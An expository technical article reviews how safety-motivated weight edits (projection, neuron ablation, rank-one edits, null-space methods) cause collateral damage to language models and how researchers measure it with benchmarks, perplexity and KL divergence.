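# Measuring collateral damage when safety edits are applied directly to model weights

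## Weight edits and what counts as collateral damage

A weight edit is a direct, targeted change to the parameters of a trained language model. Developers make such edits to remove something they consider unsafe, such as toxic language or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The parameters behind the unsafe behaviour usually serve other purposes, so an edit can cause collateral damage by weakening or altering abilities that nobody meant to change. Researchers measure this damage in several ways, each of which misses some of it.

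### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in this calculation that stay the same for every prompt. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the prompt.

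Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and researchers still use their description. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Each part takes a linear projection of the vector as input, computes a result and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and after the last layer a final matrix converts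 it into scores for the next token. Changing one layer's weights therefore changes the input to every later layer, and whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

Most safety edits also assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each of these vectors is a sum of concept vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the vector at some point in the network and each c is the vector for one concept present in the text. Each concept has its own direction, and the length along that direction gives the concept's strength (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Finding a direction takes little work. A researcher runs the model on texts with and without the concept, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from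 the other, as *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extends this kind of extraction to 1,036 concepts, using pairs of contrasting stories.

The directions that a safety edit removes can also encode content worth keeping. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He et al., 2024) compared the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on matched toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted the main directions of the difference. The two strongest corresponded to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as news and politics, which no one would want to remove. Directions can also overlap. A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation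 Steering in Language Models* (2026), it does this by letting their directions overlap. Erasing one direction would then remove part of every concept that overlaps with it.

### Why developers edit weights

Developers who want safer behaviour have alternatives to editing weights, such as filtering the output, adjusting activations while the model runs, or training the model on human preferences. According to Uppaal and colleagues, output filters often need a separately trained classifier and can slow generation down. Adjusting activations often requires extra operations at every run and changes to the model's architecture, and preference training needs a great deal of data and computing power. Uppaal and colleagues instead edited the weights once, without any gradient training and with orders of magnitude less data than preference training, and the edited model was a drop-in replacement for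 the original.

Security is another reason to edit the weights. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it, even after a successful attack. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Their argument is strongest for models that stay on a company's servers. When they trained an edited model further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cyber questions recovered, so anyone who can download the weights can undo the protection.

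Several kinds of weight edit are closed-form, meaning that developers can compute them with a formula. Projection, or orthogonalization, changes a weight matrix so that its output has no component along a chosen direction or set of directions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a neuron, an attention head or a direction to zero. A rank-one edit adds the outer product of two vectors to a weight matrix so that one chosen input gives a new output, such as "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Unlearning also makes a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities, but usually through further training. Much of the evidence on collateral damage comes from unlearning and may not fully apply to closed-form edits.

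### The intended change and everything else

Collateral damage is any loss or change of behaviour that an edit causes outside what the developer meant to change. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, put the measurable part into a formula. For a concept c, they take the original model's score on questions about c and subtract the edited model's score:

Δ(c) = U(original, c) − U(edited, c)

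Collateral damage is a large Δ anywhere other than the target, where the edit is meant to produce one. Δ measures only changes that affect a score, so it may be zero for a model that still answers correctly but has become curt or evasive after the edit.

In a small example from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An edit can make the word "Paris" less likely in the first sentence in many ways, including removing the fact about France and weakening the notion of a capital.

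Some of this spillover is incidental. A training-based method may suppress two concepts together merely because they often appear in the same texts. Other spillover is harder to avoid. A model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a thorough removal would have to remove those pieces too. Rinberg and colleagues count both as side effects. That seems right, because even an unavoidable loss affects people who needed the knowledge, and the developer can only decide whether to accept the loss after measuring it.

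### A hard case: virology

What counts as collateral damage depends on what the developer meant to change, which is often vague. Li and colleagues tried to be explicit by sorting biology into general knowledge to keep, expert-level virology to remove, and weapon recipes, which they expected to become useless without the expert knowledge. Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), is a form of gradient-trained unlearning. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous papers towards those of a novice and keeps its activations on Wikipedia text near their original values.

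Applying CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, lowered its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score only from 65.3% to 64.6%. But its score on the virology section, which covers ordinary and partly introductory material, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

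The scores alone can't establish whether that last fall is damage, because that depends on what the developer wanted. Introductory virology was on the list of things to keep, so Li and colleagues wrote that their method "unlearns too much". But the operator of a public chatbot might reasonably want a model with no virology at all, and would consider the same scores a success. Li and colleagues also suggest a middle course, in which ordinary users get the edited model and approved virologists get the original. The loss is then a drawback that somebody has knowingly accepted.

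One way to specify what an edit should remove is to imagine a model with a different training history. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result of unlearning a concept as a model that never trained on any example of it. If the concept is the weapons-related literature, the ideal model would still have trained on the textbooks and should score about as well on ordinary virology as the original did, so the fall in the score is collateral damage. If the concept is all of virology, the developer intended much of the fall. Even then, a score no better than guessing is suspicious, because a model that still knows college biology should be able to work out some of the answers. The ideal is of limited practical use because retraining a large model for comparison costs too much and, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge,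 it may be impossible to list every training example of a concept.

The developer therefore has to judge, before measuring, which losses count as collateral damage and which are part of the intended removal. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, argue that annotators or the people who build the test must decide which items fall within the requested removal, and that no later examination of the model can settle it. A developer who decides after seeing the scores can classify any loss as intended. An unclear boundary can also make an edit look more beneficial than it is. When *SoSBench* (2025) tested models after unlearning on biology and chemistry, their safety scores improved slightly, mainly because the models had become worse at biology.

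### Forget, adjacent and generic sets

Once the line is drawn between what an edit should remove and what it should keep, the test material divides into three sets. The forget set covers the edited subject, the adjacent set covers closely related material that should survive, and the generic set covers unrelated material. For an edit against hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, Ataee and Triantafillou use the WMDP questions as the forget set, MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security sections as the adjacent set, and the remaining MMLU subjects as the generic set. The virology loss in Zephyr-7B is collateral damage under this division because virology belongs to the adjacent set.

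Many evaluations have only two parts, a forget set and a general exam, and Rinberg and colleagues object that most of the damage lies between the two. A general exam can miss this damage because a 30-point fall in one of 57 subjects lowers the overall score by only about half a point. Distant subjects still need a separate test, since unlearning can damage them too. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) unlearned sets of Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict those passages badly. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the passages, 3.6 points on questions from the same domain, and 2.9 points on questions from other domains.

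Scores on an adjacent set mean little unless the set meets two conditions. Nothing in it may depend on information that the developer asked to remove, or the test will count intended removal as damage. The original model must also score well enough on it for a loss to be visible. Li and colleagues ran three further trials on Zephyr-7B that show why the second condition matters. After they unlearned physics, accuracy in related mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but the model had started less than ten points above guessing. After they unlearned international and professional law, accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

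### The measuring problem

For everything outside the target, testers usually run the same material through the original and edited models and compare the results. This is practical, and stricter than the ideal of Triantafillou and colleagues. A model that had never seen any virology would probably also be a little weaker in immunology, but when testers compare with the original, they count that weakness as damage from the edit.

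The comparison can cover only a sample of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and people write much longer ones. Rinberg and colleagues built a set of 352,961 questions around hazardous biology, which is very large for a test of this kind. Any test therefore leaves nearly all of a model's behaviour unexamined, and which damage it detects depends on the sample chosen.

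Different tests can also show very different amounts of damage to the same edited model. Li and colleagues ran an older unlearning method, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B for comparison. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%, a serious loss but still well above guessing. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the model's replies in conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible mark. A tester who ran only MMLU would have missed that the model was close to useless in conversation.

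Tuning makes this worse. Most edits have settings, such as which layers to change and how strongly, and developers try many combinations. Li and colleagues searched over the layer, the number of training steps and the weight given to preserving old behaviour. If a developer keeps the combination that does best on a particular exam, that exam was used to select the edit, so a good score on it is weak evidence about abilities it does not cover.

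Nearly all of this work uses three measures. Perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token on a text, shows whether the edited model still predicts ordinary writing as well as the original did. Benchmarks such as MMLU, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, show whether the model kept particular skills. Fine-tuning, in which a tester trains the edited model further, shows whether it can still learn new tasks normally and how easily the removed ability comes back.

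## How each kind of edit changes the weights and why it causes damage

Perplexity, benchmarks and fine-tuning all measure damage after an edit. Developers can also estimate the damage from a closed-form edit in advance, because the formula determines exactly which weights change and by how much. These estimates rely on approximations that don't cover some of the worst damage researchers have reported.

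### Projection

Take a weight matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream. For an input x, the layer adds Wx to the running total. Let r be a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that a developer wants to remove. The layer writes an amount rᵀWx along r, and subtracting that amount leaves Wx − r(rᵀWx). The developer can make this subtraction once, in the matrix itself, and it then holds for every input:

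W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. To remove several perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ together, the developer sums their outer products, P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ, and uses W′ = (I − P)W.

If the developer removes the r component from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the effect is the same as replacing each residual vector h with h − (rᵀh)r while the model runs. This is because the stream is a sum, and removing the r component from a sum is the same as removing it from each term. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these matrices: the token embeddings, positional embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs. The developer also needs to remove the r component from any bias vectors added at these points.

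If one of these matrices is left unedited, it can add the direction back. For the same reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which removed a direction at run time, removed it at all 80 layers of its model. The developer also has to remove the same direction throughout. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm to themselves, removing a different direction at each layer reduced the measured component by only about 40%.

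The edit that Uppaal and colleagues made to GPT-2 applies the subspace formula to toxicity. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), uses a few hundred matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and has four steps at each layer:

1. Subtract the non-toxic activation vector of each pair from the toxic one, and stack the results as the rows of a difference matrix T⁰.
2. Centre the matrix. The average non-toxic vector μ mostly encodes punctuation and very common words, so remove the component along μ from every row: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
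3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of T, in order of importance. Keep the top k, which was two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.
4. Build P from these k directions and multiply the layer's MLP output matrix by I − P.

The centring is essential. The full procedure lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the centring, toxicity fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense. Measuring toxicity alone would have made this version look better than the one produced by the full procedure.

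ProFS also worked almost as well when half of the pairs had their labels swapped. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its row in T, which doesn't change the directions that the decomposition finds. The projection doesn't depend on sign either, so it removes both ends of an axis. If the non-toxic end encodes something useful, the model loses that too.

A direction taken from the wrong layer may have little to do with toxicity. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extracted the top direction from each layer of GPT-2 and looked up the tokens closest to it. In the middle layers these were swear words. In the first layer they included "Painter" and "proper", and in the last they were mostly single letters and punctuation. The paper's method, GloSS, therefore pools candidate directions from all layers and scores each by how many of its closest tokens appear on a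 list of bad words. It condenses the high-scoring directions into a single subspace, which it projects out of the MLP output matrices. In Mistral-7B this subspace had 45 of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version, GLOSS, on newer models. GLOSS raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing the ranking step raised perplexity to 15.2 and also made the model more toxic, because the edit then used poorly chosen directions.

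### Overlap with useful features

Suppose a useful feature has direction u, also of length 1, whose cosine with the removed direction r is 0.3. A text containing the feature at strength a adds a·u to the residual stream, and projection turns this into a(u − 0.3r). If a later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product with u, it gets a before the edit and a(1 − 0.3²), or 0.91a, afterward. In general, the edit multiplies the feature's readout by 1 − c², where c is the cosine. If the developer removes a whole subspace, the multiplier is 1 minus the sum of the feature's squared cosines with a set of perpendicular directions that span the subspace.

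The change is larger on texts that also contain the removed concept. If that concept is present at strength b, the later layer's readout was a + 0.3b before the projection, because the two directions overlap, and is still 0.91a afterward. When a and b are equal, the readout falls from 1.3a to 0.91a, a drop of 30%, compared with 9% when the removed concept is absent. The model may or may not have relied on the extra 0.3b, but a test on encyclopedia articles, which contain little toxicity, would mostly miss the larger change.

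Unrelated directions overlap far less than this. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so removing one of them leaves the other with about 99.98% of its readout. Removing even 45 random directions would reduce the readout by only about 1.1%. On this account, removing a feature should seriously damage the features that resemble it, while removing a single random direction should do almost no damage.

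*From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction at every layer as a control. The behaviour under study survived, as expected, but the wording changed in 42 of 50 completions in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other. A change in wording is weak evidence of damage, because a tiny shift in probabilities can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and all the text after that token can then differ.

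### Ablating neurons and heads

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its output matrix, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each neuron i has a fixed column vᵢ and a coefficient mᵢ that depends on the prompt. To ablate neuron i, a developer sets its column to zero, which changes the layer's output by −mᵢvᵢ on every prompt. An attention head has its own block of columns in the attention output matrix, and zeroing that block removes everything the head contributes.

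Ablation deletes the entire vectors of a few neurons, whereas a projection removes one component from every neuron's vector. If a neuron helps with both toxic language and, for example, informal dialogue, ablating it removes both contributions. Many neurons and heads also have a nonzero average output. Later layers adapted to that constant during training, and zeroing the neuron or head removes it.

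Ablation can cause this damage and still leave the unwanted behaviour in place. In 2026 Duan and colleagues identified the neurons whose vectors lay closest to a toxic direction and set the activations of the top 500 to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing their columns. Toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining neurons could still combine to write along the toxic direction, and some with harmless-looking vectors promoted swear words when their activation was negative. In the 2025 experiments on GPT-2, Duan and colleagues found that suppressing more neurons helped little and that toxicity sometimes rebounded. A developer who keeps ablating neurons until the behaviour disappears may cause a lot of collateral damage.

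### Rank-one edits

The best-known rank-one edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced as a tool for studying how models store facts. It treats an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table in which the input k is a key and the output Wk is its value. To change the location of the Eiffel Tower, ROME takes the key k\* that the model computes at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. The change to the weights follows from a formula:

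W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of ordinary text, so it records which directions keys commonly use. Multiplying the formula by k\* gives W′k\* = v\*, as intended. Multiplying it by any other key k shows how far the edit disturbs that key:

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) · p, where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and extends it to long series of edits. The value for each disturbed key shifts by p times the shift in the edited value. If p = 0, the other fact is unchanged, and if p = 1, its value moves as far as the edited one.

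Dividing by C gives less weight to shared components that are common in ordinary text. For example, the keys k\* = (1, 1) and k = (1, 0) share only their first component. If C is the identity matrix, p is 0.5. If the first component is common, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, p is (1/9)/(10/9), or 0.1.

Summed over the whole sample, the squared disturbance is ‖v\* − Wk\*‖² / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), the smallest total possible for any change to W that sets the new value exactly. The total is small when the edited subject has an unusual key and larger when its key consists of common components. Because only the sum is minimized, most of the disturbance can still fall on a few keys.

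Measurements suggest that this happens. Hu and colleagues calculated p between pairs of facts in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. Most values clustered around zero, with a long tail of larger ones. The researchers found overlap at every layer, though less of it in larger models. A single edit should therefore leave most facts intact and noticeably disturb a few, which a small test set could easily miss.

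The disturbances add up when developers make many edits. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, severely degrade a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. But *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced some sudden collapses to code that mixed two versions of k\* in the formula. With this mix, the denominator is no longer guaranteed to be positive, and the update can become enormous.

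The same algebra explains why a rank-one edit can miss a rewording of the fact it changes. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" have different keys because their subjects differ, so ROME needs a separate edit for each.

### Estimating damage from curvature

So far the formulas describe the output of a single layer, but users only notice a change in the model's predictions. Let θ stand for all the weights, Δθ for the edit, and L for the model's loss on text that the developer wants to preserve. For a small edit, a Taylor expansion gives

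L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If training has brought the loss to a minimum, g is zero and the estimate reduces to ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. Doubling the edit then quadruples the damage.

The direction of an edit matters more than its size. An edit of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 along one with curvature 0.01. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that trained networks have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones.

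Developers seldom train language models to a minimum of the loss, so g is usually not zero. Ikram and colleagues therefore replace the change in loss with a Bregman divergence, which leaves out the linear part, and replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. For the usual language-model loss, this divergence is the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The estimate ½ΔθᵀGΔθ therefore includes any shift in the predictions, even one that improves them.

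G is far too large to store, because it has a row and a column for every weight. Ikram and colleagues use an approximation known as K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes it with two much smaller matrices. One, A, is the average outer product of the layer's inputs and matches ROME's C apart from scale. The other, S, measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the layer's output. An edit ΔW to one layer then has an estimated damage of ½ tr(S ΔW A ΔWᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Substituting each kind of edit gives a short expression:

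| Edit | Change to the matrix | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Projection along r | −rrᵀW | ½ (rᵀSr) × average of (rᵀWx)² |
| Ablation of neuron i | −vᵢ in column i | ½ (vᵢᵀSvᵢ) × average of mᵢ² |
| Rank-one edit, with δ = v\* − Wk\* | δk\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) | ½ (δᵀSδ) × average of p² |

Each estimate multiplies how sensitive the predictions are to the altered direction by how strongly the edit acts on ordinary text. A projection does little damage if the layer rarely writes along r, or if later layers make little use of what it writes there. Skipping the centring in ProFS was so harmful because the average direction μ is present in nearly every sentence and the model's predictions of common words depend on it.

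### Edits designed to avoid damage

If an edit had no effect on ordinary inputs, the averages in the table would be zero. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed to prevent such effects. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P onto its null space, the directions orthogonal to all of those keys. Multiplying any update Δ by P gives ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer's output for the sampled facts stays the same.

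The difference from MEMIT is small on paper. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, Kₚ the keys from earlier edits, and R the gap between the wanted values and the current ones. The two updates are

MEMIT: Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT trades off accuracy on the preserved facts against accuracy on the new ones, whereas AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that leave the preserved facts intact, and fits the new facts within that limit. If a new fact's key lies entirely in the span of K₀, none of the allowed changes can affect the output for that key, so the edit fails.

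Almost no direction in a real model is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's score on prompts about subjects similar to the edited ones had fallen from 89.5 to 67.9.

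*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated that experiment, got 69.0, and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, but deteriorated after about 5,000, with losses in general tasks and refusal behaviour. One likely reason is that the method computes K₀ only once, from the unedited model. Edits to an early layer change the keys that reach later layers, but the method still protects the old ones.

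CrispEdit relaxes AlphaEdit's constraint that a layer's output stay unchanged, which is stricter than necessary because the predictions don't depend on every part of that output. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within a single layer, every update AlphaEdit's exact constraint permits also has zero damage under G, though the reverse need not hold. CrispEdit uses the same algebra, but in training rather than in a closed-form edit. It trains the model on the new facts by gradient descent and, before each step, removes the part of the gradient that lies in high-curvature directions.

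Ikram and colleagues inserted 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported an average capability loss below 1%. With facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the average over five benchmarks fell from 64.2 to 63.8, compared with 46.5 after AlphaEdit. Within that small average loss, the score fell 3.0 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and rose 2.5 on the mathematics test GSM8K, so individual abilities changed more than the average did.

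AlphaEdit did more damage despite a stricter constraint. Ikram and colleagues explain that the true null space is too small for thousands of edits, so AlphaEdit has to treat many slightly used directions as unused, and the edits then disturb them.

These results come from inserting facts, and removing a behaviour may be harder. A developer can often store a new fact in many ways and choose one that relies on directions the model hardly uses for ordinary text. If an unsafe behaviour depends on directions the model needs for ordinary text, restricting the edit to low-curvature directions would protect those directions but leave some of the behaviour in place.

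### Which layers to edit

The same projection can do little damage or ruin the model, depending on the layer where it starts. In 2025 Duan and colleagues projected the toxic subspace out of Mistral-7B's MLPs from a chosen layer up to the last. Starting from layer 3 raised perplexity from 7.5 to 9.7, while starting from layer 2 raised it to 231.7, although the two edits differ by only one layer's MLP.

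Overlap between features can't explain this by itself, because the removed directions were the same in both cases. The expressions in the table allow for it because they depend on how much each layer writes along those directions and how sensitive the predictions are to what it writes. Layer 2 may write heavily along them for reasons unrelated to toxicity. An early change also passes through nearly the whole network, so many later layers can amplify it. A developer would have to calculate the estimate for each layer to get a warning, and at a perplexity of 231.7 the small-edit approximation would be useless for predicting the size of the damage.

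Other models follow the same pattern. In the 2026 experiments, starting projection in the early layers of Qwen3-14B severely raised perplexity, while starting somewhere between layers 8 and 16 reduced toxicity with only a modest rise in perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues also start in the middle of the network. In the upper layers of GPT-2, they found that the changes in token probabilities from editing each layer separately added up to almost the same change as editing all those layers together. Where that holds, developers can test one layer at a time and leave out those where editing does the most damage. The test did not cover early layers, so the finding may not apply to them.

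### Where the estimates fail

The quadratic estimate holds for small edits, but a projection may not be small, because it removes an entire component at once. Gradual edits can also move the weights too far for the estimate to hold. In a test on a small image classifier, Ikram and colleagues could calculate the exact Hessian, and they recomputed it whenever the weights had changed by more than 25% because the old one had become inaccurate.

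Layer normalisation also changes features perpendicular to the removed direction, even though the overlap calculation predicts no effect on them. Transformers rescale the residual vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so removing one component makes all the others larger. If the removed direction accounted for 20% of the vector's squared length, the other components grow by about 12%.

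All of these estimates also depend on the text the developer used to compute them. C, K₀ and G usually come from Wikipedia or similar material, which rarely exercises some abilities, such as following a long set of instructions or writing in a minority language. Those abilities have little effect on the averages, so an edit could destroy one of them even when the estimated damage is close to zero.

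The hardest result to explain comes from a control edit with no safety purpose. In 2026, Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the toxic one. Toxicity hardly changed, but the perplexity of Qwen3-8B rose from 10.6 to 13.8, compared with 11.4 after removing the toxic subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 12.6 after removing the random subspace and 11.2 after removing the toxic one. The gap was small but in the same direction in the two other models they report. The models apparently rely less on the toxic directions than on random ones to predict ordinary text, which fits the curvature account. But the amount of damage from removing a random subspace does not fit the overlap calculation, which predicts a loss of around 1% per feature for a subspace like Mistral's. Small losses to every feature may add up over many layers, or the random subspace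 may include part of a few directions the model depends on heavily.

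## Perplexity and output divergence

Testers usually begin with perplexity and KL divergence, which need no exam questions or graders and take little enough compute to run after every edit. In 2024, researchers used perplexity to find edits that had destroyed models without anyone noticing. Milder damage is harder to detect because both measures are averages.

### How the two measures work

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a text of N tokens,

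perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An average loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.39.

KL divergence compares two models at the same point in a text. If P is the original model's distribution over the vocabulary and Q is the edited model's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

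where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and testers average it over many positions or prompts.

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model assigns to the token that came next, while KL divergence compares the original and edited models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary. If the test text were sampled from the original model, the expected rise in loss per token after an edit would equal the KL. On human-written text, the edited model may predict some tokens better than the original did, so perplexity can stay flat or fall while KL grows. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls perplexity a capability metric and KL a distance metric. The paper studies compressed models, which should behave like the originals. A safety edit should also preserve the original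 model's behavior outside its target, so a distance metric is closer to what its developer wants to measure.

KL divergence depends on which model's distribution comes first. Suppose an edit raises the probability of an unwanted token from 0.0001 to 0.05 and shrinks all the others in proportion. With the original model first, as is usual, the KL divergence is about 0.05 nats. With the edited model first, it is about 0.26 nats, because the token's log-ratio is then weighted by 0.05 instead of 0.0001. The usual order therefore gives little weight to tokens that the original model almost never produced.

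Testers often compute perplexity on Wikipedia articles, such as those in WikiText-2, and KL on prompts unrelated to the edit. Many compute KL only on the first token of the model's answer. Dutta and colleagues instead averaged KL over every token of every answer option in a multiple-choice test.

### Collapse after a single edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME, the rank-one method, to edit GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote nonsense after they inserted one fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

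To find out how common this was, the researchers separately applied each edit from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing fact editors, to the original model. Running benchmarks after each edit would have taken too long, so they computed perplexity on 50 sentences and looked for outliers. They then ran three benchmarks on the 30 edited models with the highest perplexity. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict a passage's last word. Average scores on all three had dropped to about the level of guessing.

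A few outliers weren't enough to show that perplexity was generally a good substitute for benchmarks, so Yang and colleagues tested this directly. They built a text set called ME-PPL (Model Editing-Perplexity), with 10,000 English sentences averaging about 23 words. Half came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and most of the rest came from other web text, Wikipedia and news. They also made smaller versions with 1,000 and 50 sentences. They then edited GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, using whatever methods worked, to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity. Twenty levels were spread between the original value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000.

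Yang and colleagues found that higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task they tried, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. But the perplexities covered a very wide range. Llama2-7b starts at 37.25, so if its levels were evenly spaced, only about two would have been below 100. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a model with a perplexity of 1,000 is broken, but weak evidence about the rises of roughly 10% that safety edits often cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledged part of this limit when they proposed using perplexity to catch drastic changes in an edited model, not to compare the abilities of different models precisely.

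They next searched for collapses systematically, using four editing methods and two sets of facts and counting any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. The search took about 43 days on one A100 processor. With ROME and CounterFact, single edits ruined all three models:

| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Original perplexity | Highest perplexity after one edit | PIQA before | PIQA after that edit |
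|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 77 | 68.39 | 179,838 | 70.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50.34 | 184,391 | 75.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 21 | 37.25 | 7,751 | 78.5% | 50.9% |

Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA. In each model, fewer than 0.4% of the edits caused a collapse, and Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations missed the problem because they tested only a sample of edits or reported averages.

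The tests then in use could also be misleading about an individual edit. Locality, the usual measure of whether an edit leaves unrelated facts alone, was perfect for an edit that changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. Yet that edit raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 6,274.74 and cut its PIQA score to 54.6%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality score of zero, the worst possible, but it left perplexity practically unchanged at 68.38, and PIQA was still 70.8%. Locality is measured on a few short factual prompts, so it can miss general damage and exaggerate a local change.

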